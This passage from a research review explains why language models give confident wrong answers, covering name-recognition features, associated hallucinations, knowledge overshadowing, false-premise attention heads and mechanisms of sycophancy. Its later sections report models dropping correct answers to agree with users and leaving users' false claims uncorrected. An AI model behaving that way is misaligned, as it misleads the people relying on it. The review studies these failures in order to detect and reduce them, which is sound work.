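Recognition also affects how the model looks up facts. Ferrando and colleagues patched activations between prompts about known and unknown entities and found that early attention heads gather a name's tokens into its last token. Later heads read facts from that position and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads in Gemma 2 2B promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and another promoted "NBA".

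These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and steering with the "known" feature increased it even to an unknown one. For the table, the researchers compared each steering direction with ten random ones and counted how often its effect on average attention was significantly larger. The one poor result, for Gemma 2 9B, may be specific to the feature they chose, because the next-best "unknown" feature had a significantly larger effect than nine of the ten random directions. For the Gemma models, steering was at most a quarter as strong as in the experiments on declining to answer.

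In these models, an active "unknown" feature makes the model more likely to decline and makes retrieval harder. Wrongly recognising a name would have the opposite effects. The attention heads would attend strongly to the name even though the requested fact isn't stored with it, and would probably pick up whatever the model associates with similar names.

Steering had only a small effect on stated confidence. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the "known" feature slightly strengthened that leaning, and steering with the "unknown" feature made "Yes" less likely for known entities.

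The researchers also looked for signs of doubt after the model had read the whole question. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. The researchers had excluded questions the model declined to answer, so this sign of doubt was often present when the model answered anyway.

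### Models without a default to decline

Not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, describes answering as the default for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei gave the model 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. It got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined one. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. A recent date, rather than a lack of knowledge, seems to have triggered the refusals.

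Kazei could also use steering to make most of the wrong answers start with the opening words of a refusal. But only about a third of these replies became actual refusals, and simply forcing the same opening words produced the same share. Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the originally correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins, not the model's knowledge. Wrong answers could also have high probability, with the five most confident averaging about 0.95 per token.

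Training probably explains much of the difference between models. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had confidently answered wrongly, and that the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent step. If a model doesn't decline by default, recognising a name can't switch that behaviour off, and the model's confident errors need another explanation.

### Invented names in a familiar format

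If the circuit works this way, a model should decline a question about an invented name, because nothing activates the "known" features. Researchers can invent names by recombining parts of real ones. *HalluLens* (2025), for instance, tests models with made-up animals, plants and medicines, including an animal called "Penapis lusitanica".

The prediction holds for some models and fails badly for others. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that when users asked what a non-existent concept meant, models invented an answer 33.4% of the time on average. Across the whole benchmark, the rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that abstained more often on non-existent concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so some of them may have a higher default $d$ without being better at recognising names.

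When users asked instead whether the concept existed, the error rate fell to 16.2%. A yes-or-no question makes it easier to reject the concept, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, the models often had some sign that a concept was not real and still explained it.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports similar behaviour in 17 models that write code. The prompts asked for things that were theoretically impossible or that relied on plausible but non-existent entities. Some replies warned that something was wrong but carried out the request anyway, which suggests that noticing an unfamiliar name is not always enough to make a model decline. The two oldest models gave such a warning in only 4% of their hallucinations, so nearly all of them were worded confidently. Models that hallucinated less often tended to hedge more when they did, though with only 17 models the trend is uncertain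 (p = 0.06).

In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues tested stated confidence by making up 200 names for bacteria and asking 57 models how much they knew about each. Some names were plainly silly, such as "Blue Apple", and others followed the Latin format of real species names. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge for at most 0.5% of prompts, and the weakest for about 65%. If claims of "limited" knowledge also count, the range is roughly 0.5% to 92%, but this is harder to interpret because one of the three question formats did not let the model say that it knew nothing.

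These tests checked whether models behave as the circuit predicts, but didn't measure the "known" and "unknown" features themselves. The models' behaviour differed so much that the prediction can't hold for all of them.

### Near-miss names

A name that is almost right, such as "Michael Joordan", should lead the model to answer if it activates the features for Michael Jordan, and to decline if it activates the "unknown name" features. Answering might be more helpful, since the user has probably misspelled the name.

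In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature activated on "Michael Joordan", on "20 Angry Men" (altered from the film *12 Angry Men*) and on "Turquoise Submarine" (altered from the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine"). Both altered titles keep the last word of the real one, so the feature must depend on more than that word, as we would expect if early attention heads have already combined the whole name. Ferrando and colleagues chose these names as illustrations and did not measure how often near-misses activate the "known" or "unknown" feature.

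Münch and colleagues ran the most systematic test of near-miss names. Fifty combine a real genus with an invented species, as in "Escherichia phantasmus", and another fifty combine an invented genus with a real species name. If recognising part of a name is enough to switch off "I don't know", models should claim more knowledge about these names than about wholly invented ones. The overall rates combine all four groups of names, so they don't show whether this happens.

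No known experiment has tested the prediction in the form that matters most for adversarial inputs. Such a test would alter a famous name step by step and record both the model's answers and its "known" and "unknown" features.

### Famous names with obscure questions

The circuit's clearest prediction of a confident error is that a famous name should suppress the model's tendency to decline even if the model lacks the requested fact. Word order can make this more likely. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", "born" comes after the name, and a feature at the name's last token can only use the text up to that point. A later feature could still take the whole question into account and restore the tendency to decline.

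Suppressing the "known" features eventually made the model decline the Karpathy question, which directly supports the prediction, though this is only one example in one model. Qwen3-1.7B's behaviour on obscure facts also looks consistent with the circuit, but a model that answers by default would behave the same way whether or not it recognised the name.

A proper test would ask the model questions it can't answer about both famous and little-known people. If recognising a name makes the model less likely to say "I don't know", it should say so less often about the famous people, and suppressing the "known" features should remove most of the difference. No known study has done this on a large scale. The dataset from Ferrando and colleagues would be a good starting point, because an entity counts as known once the model gets two facts about it right, and the model may still not know the others.

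## How a strong association passes for a known fact

Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy probably depended on association as well as recognition. A question can ask for one fact while its words are more strongly linked, in the training text, to another answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right continuation is Honolulu, but Obama's name appears so often near Chicago that a model may choose Chicago instead. (The paper treats it as a fact that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught law there but studied elsewhere, so the association can mislead people too.)

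A toy calculation shows how this can produce a confident answer. Suppose that Obama's name adds 8 to the logit of "Chicago" and 3 to that of "Honolulu", while the words "was born in" add 1 and 3. The totals are 9 for "Chicago" and 6 for "Honolulu". If these are the only candidates, "Chicago" gets a probability of 0.95. The words "was born in" favoured the right answer, but the name had a larger effect, and the final probability doesn't show that the two parts of the input favoured different answers.

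### Two kinds of wrong answer

Cheang and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 unfinished sentences built from Wikidata. Each left out a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The test did not cover birthplaces, so the Obama example is only an illustration. They compared each model's greedy answer with the one in Wikidata.

They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. To measure this, they stopped later tokens from attending to the name and compared the next-token probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

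$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P) + H(Q)\big), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities, $M$ is their average and $H$ is entropy. With entropy in bits, the divergence runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If blocking the name changes the probabilities of two candidates from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.01. If it changes them to 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the divergence is about 0.28.

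The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as the cut-off. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations and all other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations were therefore about 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

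The labels are approximate. A large divergence shows that the answer depended on the name, but it doesn't show that the training text contained a misleading association. For instance, a father's name guessed from the surname might be labeled "associated". The cut-off is also strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many of those must fall below it. Some errors labeled "unassociated" probably depend on the name as much as those correct answers do.

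### The same route as a correct answer

Earlier research on factual recall found much the same route that Ferrando and colleagues traced in Gemma 2. Attention moves information from the name to the last token, where the upper layers turn it into an answer.

Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step separately and measured how much the output changed. They corrupted the name's representation one layer at a time, blocked attention from the last token to the name in windows of five layers, and corrupted the last token's representation. Associated hallucinations depended on the same components in the same layers as correct answers did. Unassociated hallucinations were much less sensitive to the disruptions.

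The attention result partly follows from the method, since the researchers had used attention to sort the errors. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the other two interventions as independent confirmation. But the name's representation can only affect the last token through attention, so corrupting it interferes with the same flow of information. The three results are therefore closer to a single finding than to three independent ones.

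Other measurements agree with it. In Llama, the activation vectors for the name were almost as long before associated hallucinations as before correct answers, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers before unassociated ones. A likely reason is how often the name appeared in training, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia page views:

| Popularity of the person (Llama) | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
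|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Llama made fewer errors about famous people, but a larger share of those errors were associated, about 29% in the highest band compared with 1% in the lowest. This fits the idea that a familiar name can lead to a confident error, though the base models in this study had not been trained to decline to answer.

At the last token, where the answer begins, the vectors within each of the three groups were similar in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). By layer 25 of Llama, this similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, because each vector now contained information about a particular person. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, probably because the shared wording of the prompts dominated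 those vectors.

Cheang and colleagues also computed silhouette coefficients, which are near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The coefficient for correct answers and unassociated hallucinations was 0.40 in Llama and 0.33 in Mistral, while for correct answers and associated hallucinations it was 0.002 and −0.001.

Correct answers and associated hallucinations also overlapped in confidence, with low entropy for both, while unassociated hallucinations had high entropy. Part of this pattern may also come from the sorting, because blocking a name will usually change a sharp prediction based on it more than a vague one. The study measured entropy, answer probability and agreement among samples, but not confident wording or stated confidence.

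### Detecting the errors

The practical consequence is that most signs of error work for one kind of hallucination and fail for the other. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried answer probability, the person's popularity and, in a smaller test, agreement among five samples. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
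|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Answer probability was no better than chance at separating associated hallucinations from correct answers. For Mistral, it scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance, while the probe on the last token scored 0.63.

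Even the best probe would be hard to use. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of Llama's associated hallucinations but also flagged 32% of the correct answers. Across all of Llama's answers in those two groups, it would flag about 845 errors and 1,125 correct answers.

Training a model to decline had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline on unassociated hallucinations while keeping its correct answers. It then declined 82% of new unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of associated ones, no more often than it declined correct answers (29.5%). Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the rate for associated ones only to 33%.

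### Knowledge overshadowing

Cheang and colleagues studied associations with a name. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ask more generally when one part of a prompt will make a model overlook another. In one of their examples, a model is asked for a famous singer in North Korea and names Kim Jong Un. The model associates "North Korea" with him so strongly that "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

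Their definition compares two sets of true statements with some words in common. The more popular set has $m$ statements that combine the shared words $X$ with distinguishing words $x_a$ and lead to the answer $Y_a$. The other has $n$ statements that combine $X$ with $x_b$ and lead to $Y_b$. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains $x_b$ but the model still answers $Y_a$. Zhang and colleagues measure it with the relative hallucination rate:

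$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, x_a)}$$

$R$ is how often the model gives the popular answer when that answer is wrong, divided by how often it does so when the answer is right. If the rates are 0.3 and 0.9, $R$ is 0.33. An $R$ of 1 would mean that swapping the distinguishing words made no difference to how often the model gives the popular answer.

The law relates this rate to relative popularity, $P = m/n$:

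$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Both $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to data. $P_c$ is the popularity ratio at which the fitted rate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rate rises above that point. Doubling $P$ always adds the same amount:

$$R(2P) - R(P) = \alpha \log 2$$

With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $P_c = 2$, and natural logarithms, $R$ is 0.32 at a ratio of 10 popular statements to 1 rare one, 0.46 at 20 to 1, and 0.60 at 40 to 1. Each doubling adds 0.14. Increasing the ratio by 10 matters much less at the high end, where going from 100 to 110 adds only 0.02. The formula can't hold at every ratio, because it gives a negative rate below $P_c$ and rises without limit above it.

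Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for model size and for relative length, which is the total length of the shared and distinguishing words divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count one distinguishing word and six shared ones, so the relative length is 7. A short qualification is therefore easier to overshadow in a long prompt. For example, when asked a short question about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. It answered 50% when the word "dead" appeared within a longer description of the experiment.

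### Tests of the law

In the main test, researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with popularity ratios from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. Because they controlled every statement in the training data, false data can't explain the errors. The rate of overshadowing rose roughly in line with the logarithm of each factor. The effect of model size is harder to isolate than the effect of popularity, because the models came from several families and differed in more than size.

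Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted law to predict how often existing models would make errors after fine-tuning on artificial facts. In one task, five descriptions of events had the answer "Dubai" and one had "Istanbul", and the model tended to answer "Dubai" for all of them. The predicted error rates differed from the observed rates by 8.0% on average in relative terms, equivalent to predicting 54% when the observed rate was 50%. This is good evidence that imbalance alone can cause such errors, but weaker evidence about ordinary knowledge, because nothing in the events indicated which city was correct and the model could only memorise the pairings.

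To test a model trained on natural text, the researchers used OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of the dominant combination in the training data and none of the combination in the question. The zero count makes the popularity ratio undefined, and the model may have lacked the relevant knowledge rather than had it overshadowed. The other examples have less extreme ratios and all follow the predicted direction, but five published prompts aren't enough to establish the formula for natural text.

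The overshadowed information does not disappear completely. Zhang and colleagues removed words from the prompt to find the ones that the model was neglecting, then chose answers by how much those words raised their probability:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt without the words})$$

Suppose the word "singer" raises the probability of a singer's name from 0.01 to 0.05 and leaves Kim Jong Un at 0.6. Kim Jong Un is still the most probable answer, but the singer ranks first if answers are ranked by how much the word raises their probability. On the synthetic test, ranking answers this way raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The model was therefore using the distinguishing words to some extent, but not enough to change its first choice.

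The law predicts how often a model gives the wrong answer, not how confident it is. But in the extreme case where the distinguishing words have no effect, the model assigns the wrong answer the same probability as it would in a prompt where that answer was right, so it is just as confident.

### When the usual answer is wrong

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the link to confidence more directly. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a university and an employer, and tied surnames to attributes with a strength $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the surname determines the attribute 90% of the time, and otherwise the attribute is random. As $\rho$ rose, probes and measures based on token probabilities became much worse at detecting hallucinations. Models that had learned to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less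 often. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

The researchers then tried real questions on four larger models, including GPT-5. They estimated the strength of each association from how often the entities in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap increased, the models stated higher confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, and their answers agreed more across ten samples. These averages may include correct answers, and questions about closely linked entities may be easier. Tests of methods for detecting wrong answers are better evidence, because they compare wrong answers with right ones. On the two open models where Wang and colleagues could test a full range of these methods, most did barely better than chance when the overlap was highest.

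They also give a mathematical argument, using kernel regression, a much simpler kind of learner than a language model. In one region of the inputs, the label is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, so its average is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, a learner with enough data outputs a value close to 0.98 even for inputs in this region that it has never seen. If a high output counts as confidence, no threshold below 0.98 will flag its errors there.

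Yet the learner's confidence is justified on average, since the usual label is right 99 times in 100 when questions arrive at random. Someone who deliberately asks about the exceptions can get a confident error nearly every time. This is one way an input can be adversarial without odd wording or false statements.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built an early test, *TruthfulQA*, from 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, from health to politics. For just over half of the set, they tried candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped most of those it answered correctly. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

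The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had predicted this pattern if the false answers came from the training text, because larger models imitate that text better. Choosing questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong makes that model look worse, but *TruthfulQA* reports the same trend across different model families. One difference from overshadowing is that the training text here repeats the falsehood, whereas Zhang and colleagues got errors from true statements alone.

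That scaling result applies to a particular generation of models. Lin and colleagues later added an appendix on newer models, which did better but still far worse than people. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on them, and a high score today is weak evidence of how a model handles misconceptions outside the set.

### Recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues first posted their study in October 2025 as *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. It claimed that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states but only patterns of knowledge recall". The later version has a question as its title and says the internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

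The softer claim fits the data better, because something in the activations separates some of these errors from correct answers. The last-token probe's AUROC for associated hallucinations is 0.69 in Llama (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) and 0.63 in Mistral, both reliably above the chance level of 0.5. The probe need not be detecting truth as such, and could be picking up a remaining difference in how strongly the two groups depend on the name. A few simple probes also can't rule out a better signal elsewhere in the model.

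*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence of truth signals. The researchers trained probes on the answer tokens in 12 models, then blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether each probe's prediction changed. For some answers it did, which means that the probe had relied on information flowing from the question. For others it barely changed, so the probe must have been using the answer itself. Answers in the first group were more often correct and involved more popular entities.

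Luo and colleagues also took correctly answered questions and replaced the subject with one from another question, which should make the answer false. Verdicts changed much more often in the first group than in the second. But a random new subject usually has no association with the old answer either, so a probe that detected only association would react the same way. A stricter test would keep the subject and change the question, for example from where Obama began his political career to where he was born. "Chicago" would still be associated with him but would no longer be the correct answer.

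The probes in *HACK* still detected many errors that the models made with high certainty, which seems to be stronger evidence for a truth signal. But Simhi and colleagues only used questions that the model had answered correctly under another prompt, so its activations could contain signs of both the right answer and the wrong one. Cheang and colleagues did not filter their questions this way. For some of their associated hallucinations, the model may never have learned the right answer, so a probe would have no competing fact to detect.

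## How a false statement in the question gets accepted

The wrong answers discussed so far mostly come from what a model learned in training, but a question can also supply a wrong answer by assuming or stating something false. Models often accept false claims that they would contradict if asked about them directly, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why they accept them.

### Attention heads that carry the false claim

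In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in two older models, the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took facts about prizes and films from Wikidata and kept those the model stated correctly when asked. They changed one detail in each and built a question around the false version. In their main example, Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize became a 1920 prize. A reply counted as correct if it contained the true detail, here 1921.

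By this standard, the 13B model got 24.3% of the film questions and 4.8% of the prize questions right. The scoring is harsh, since a reply that rejected the 1920 prize without giving the right year would count as wrong. Even so, the model had stated all these facts correctly when asked directly.

To find the components responsible, the researchers followed each question with a fill-in-the-blank sentence about the true fact. They then tested one attention head at a time:

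1. They ran the model on the original question and stored the output of every head.
2. They replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and stored the outputs again.
3. They ran the original question once more, giving one head its output from the second run and holding all the others at their values from the first.

The influence of head $h$ is the resulting change in the logit of the true answer $o$:

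$$E_h = z'_o - z_o$$

If the true answer's logit is normally 2.0 and rises to 2.6 after the swap, the head's influence is 0.6. The information that head picked up from the false detail had been lowering that logit. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the 7B model's layers, had much more influence than the rest. Yuan and colleagues call them false premise heads.

They then silenced these heads by setting their output to zero at the tokens of the false detail:

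| Model | Questions | Heads silenced | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | Films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |

Silencing random heads made almost no difference on the film questions. In the 7B model, silencing heads found with prize questions worked about as well on film questions as silencing heads found with film questions. In the 13B model, silencing heads found with prize questions resulted in 38% to 63% correct answers on film questions, depending on how the prize questions were worded.

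This is good evidence that a few heads help a false claim override a known fact, but it's less clear what the heads do. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these heads attend only to nearby words and so miss the conflict between the person and the false detail. They base this on the attention patterns of two heads in individual examples.

Ferrando and colleagues found that early heads also gather the tokens of a name into one place, which suggests a simpler explanation. Silencing such heads at the false detail may just stop the model from reading it, so the model fills in the true year without detecting any conflict. Silencing the same heads on questions without false details would help test this explanation, because if it is right, the model should fail to read true details too.

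Yuan and colleagues also report that the models were more uncertain when they accepted a false premise, but their evidence doesn't settle how confident these errors were. On the film questions, their best measure of uncertainty identified the 13B model's wrong answers with an AUROC above 0.9. But that measure uses the answer key to pool the probabilities of all the correct samples, while counting each wrong sample separately even if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. This makes wrong answers look more uncertain by construction. Two measures based only on token probabilities were far less effective at identifying wrong answers.

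### How firmly the user states the claim

Sakib, Das and Ahmed (2025), in *Battling Misinformation*, tested whether it matters how sure the user sounds. They gave eight open models a false statement followed by a question. One prompt claimed that the sun rises in the west, then asked how long it takes to go from sunrise to sunset. The false statement began with "As we know", "I think" or, for two of the models, "I guess". GPT-4o judged the replies, and an attack succeeded if the reply left the statement uncorrected. These are the success rates:

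| Model | "As we know" | "I think" | "I guess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.0% | 18.7% | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.4% | 26.3% | |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 47.8% | 39.2% | |
| Phi 3 3.8B | 52.6% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| LLaVA 7B | 66.5% | 49.3% | |
| MistralLite 7B | 69.9% | 62.7% | |
| Falcon 7B | 73.7% | 64.1% | |

Six models accepted the claim 4 to 17 percentage points less often when the user sounded less sure, but Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 accepted it more often. The percentages are consistent with a set of 209 prompts, so Llama 3.1's increase is small, from 10 prompts to 21, but Phi 3's is too large to dismiss. The phrase "I think" presents the claim as the user's opinion, and Phi 3 may correct opinions less often than statements of fact.

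Some of the claims are barely false. All eight models accepted that the Sistine Chapel is in Rome, though it is in Vatican City, which Rome surrounds. Seven accepted that the Amazon is the longest river, which is disputed. These claims inflate the success rates, but they can't explain the differences between columns, because the same claims appear in each.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports much larger effects. It grades queries from 0 to 4 by how strongly they presuppose a claim. The table shows accuracy on false claims with and without reasoning (intermediate steps the model writes before it answers).

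| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | 72.7% | 59.4% | 47.9% | 30.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B, no reasoning | 74.7% | 59.3% | 61.7% | 41.4% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 80.0% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% |

Reasoning reduced the drop between level 0 and level 4 from 38 to 25 points for Qwen and from 57 to 49 points for GPT-OSS. The models were right about most of these claims when the query presupposed nothing, so many of their errors at higher levels can't come from missing knowledge.

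Sakib and colleagues changed only the opening words of a claim that every prompt stated outright, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable. Both studies varied how sure the user sounded and recorded whether the model agreed. We can't tell from either result how confident the model was, or whether a firm tone from the user makes the reply sound firmer.

### Letting a claim pass without using it

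Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) tested the "As we know" format on newer models in *AdversaRiskQA*, using 400 prompts about health, finance and law. Every prompt used this strong wording, so the results can't show whether weaker wording would have helped. They used GPT-5-mini to grade whether a reader of the reply would realise that the claim was false, and its grades matched human reviewers' on 90 to 95% of a sample.

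| Model | All replies | After removing failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.3% | 85.5% |

Failed replies were empty, repeated the prompt or contained stray formatting. The second column excludes every prompt that drew a failed reply from any model. The percentages imply that about 225 prompts remained, so Qwen3-Next-80B's lead over GPT-5 amounts to about eight prompts. With those prompts removed, the GPT-OSS models improved much less than the Qwen models, which suggests that most of the GPT-OSS errors were real failures to correct the claim.

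Many of the questions, however, don't depend on the false claim. In one prompt, the user claims that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason, then asks who authorises a search warrant. A model can answer this correctly without mentioning the claim about identification. The benchmark counts that as a failure because the user may go on believing the claim. A model that explains why Einstein won a prize in 1920 makes a different error, because its answer itself contains the falsehood.

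Szelestey and colleagues also tested whether false claims in the prompt made the rest of the answer less accurate. They split long answers from Qwen3-30B into separate facts and checked each by web search. The answers contained 7.70 correct facts on average with the false claim in the prompt and 7.65 without it. For this model at least, leaving a false claim unchallenged usually did little harm to the rest of the answer.

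Natural questions are harder in another way, because nobody has planted an obvious error in them. Wagner compared 500 sound questions from Reddit with 500 that rested on a false assumption. Models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked whether a question's assumptions held, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84. The score was somewhat lower for false assumptions, but the model still accepted most of them.

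The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 results above, from Arena and for Claude Mythos Preview, suggest that the problem has shrunk for the best models but not disappeared.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user despite the evidence. It resembles accepting a false premise because the prompt also contains a wrong answer, but in sycophancy the user states that answer as an opinion or objects to the right one.

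*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how a user's stated opinion leads a model to a wrong answer. The researchers used science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. They gave the model each question once on its own and once with an opinion that named a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it.

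A comparison version leaves out the opinion and swaps the letters of two options, so that the right answer moves from, say, D to B. The model's letter changes here too, but because the correct letter has changed. A component that matters for both changes probably helps select answers in general. If it matters only when the user gives an opinion, it probably handles the opinion.

The researchers patched activations from the plain prompt into the other two, one layer at a time, at the last token. They measured how far each patch restored the original letter:

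$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 with the plain prompt and −2 when the opinion is added. A patch at layer $l$ that raises $\Delta$ from −2 to 1 has an effect of (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so it undoes half of the change.

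In Llama 3.1 8B, patching into the swapped-letter prompt had almost no effect before layer 17, then a large one. With the user's opinion, the effect began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model selected an answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had earlier found that opinions shift a model's preference in late layers. The patching result helps to explain this finding, because the information that causes the shift is already at the last token by then.

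Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads and found two groups:

- **Opinion heads** are in earlier layers and mattered only when the user gave an opinion. Probes could read the user's wrong answer from their output, but not the correct answer.
- **Answer retrieval heads** are in later layers and mattered in both comparisons. Their output contained whichever answer the model was about to give.

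Ablating a few opinion heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

The opinion heads seem to track what the user believes, however the user expresses it, rather than just copying a letter from the prompt. Copying was a possible explanation because every reply began with the words "I believe the answer is", as did the user's opinion. To test this, the researchers replaced the letter with a description that shared no words with the option, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Eight of ten also matched when the model answered freely on TriviaQA, and when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one.

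Pushback that proposes no other answer acts through partly different attention heads. When the user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others contained the model's correct answer after the objection, and replacing their output with what they had produced before it helped restore that answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the original answer, leaving the model to find another.

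Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found a small set of middle-layer heads that attend strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. Steering these heads was the most effective way to reduce switches from right answers to wrong ones. The steering direction overlapped little with directions earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. A model may therefore give in to a user while keeping any internal sign that its original answer was true.

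Like the false premise heads, Chen and colleagues' opinion heads are in fairly early layers, and silencing a few heads of either kind can restore an answer the model knows. But Yuan and colleagues silenced heads at the false detail, while Chen and colleagues measured the output of heads at the last token. The two groups may have found two stages of one process or two separate processes.

The opinion heads could also plausibly lead to confident errors. They influence the ordinary answer retrieval heads, which then retrieve the user's wrong answer much as they would retrieve a right one. In the late layers, the wrong answer's probability among the four letters rose sharply, as the right answer's did with the plain prompt. The study didn't have the models report how sure they were, so this is evidence only about answer probability. It also kept only the questions on which the models adopted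 the user's wrong answer, so it can't show how often they do so.

### The search for H-Neurons

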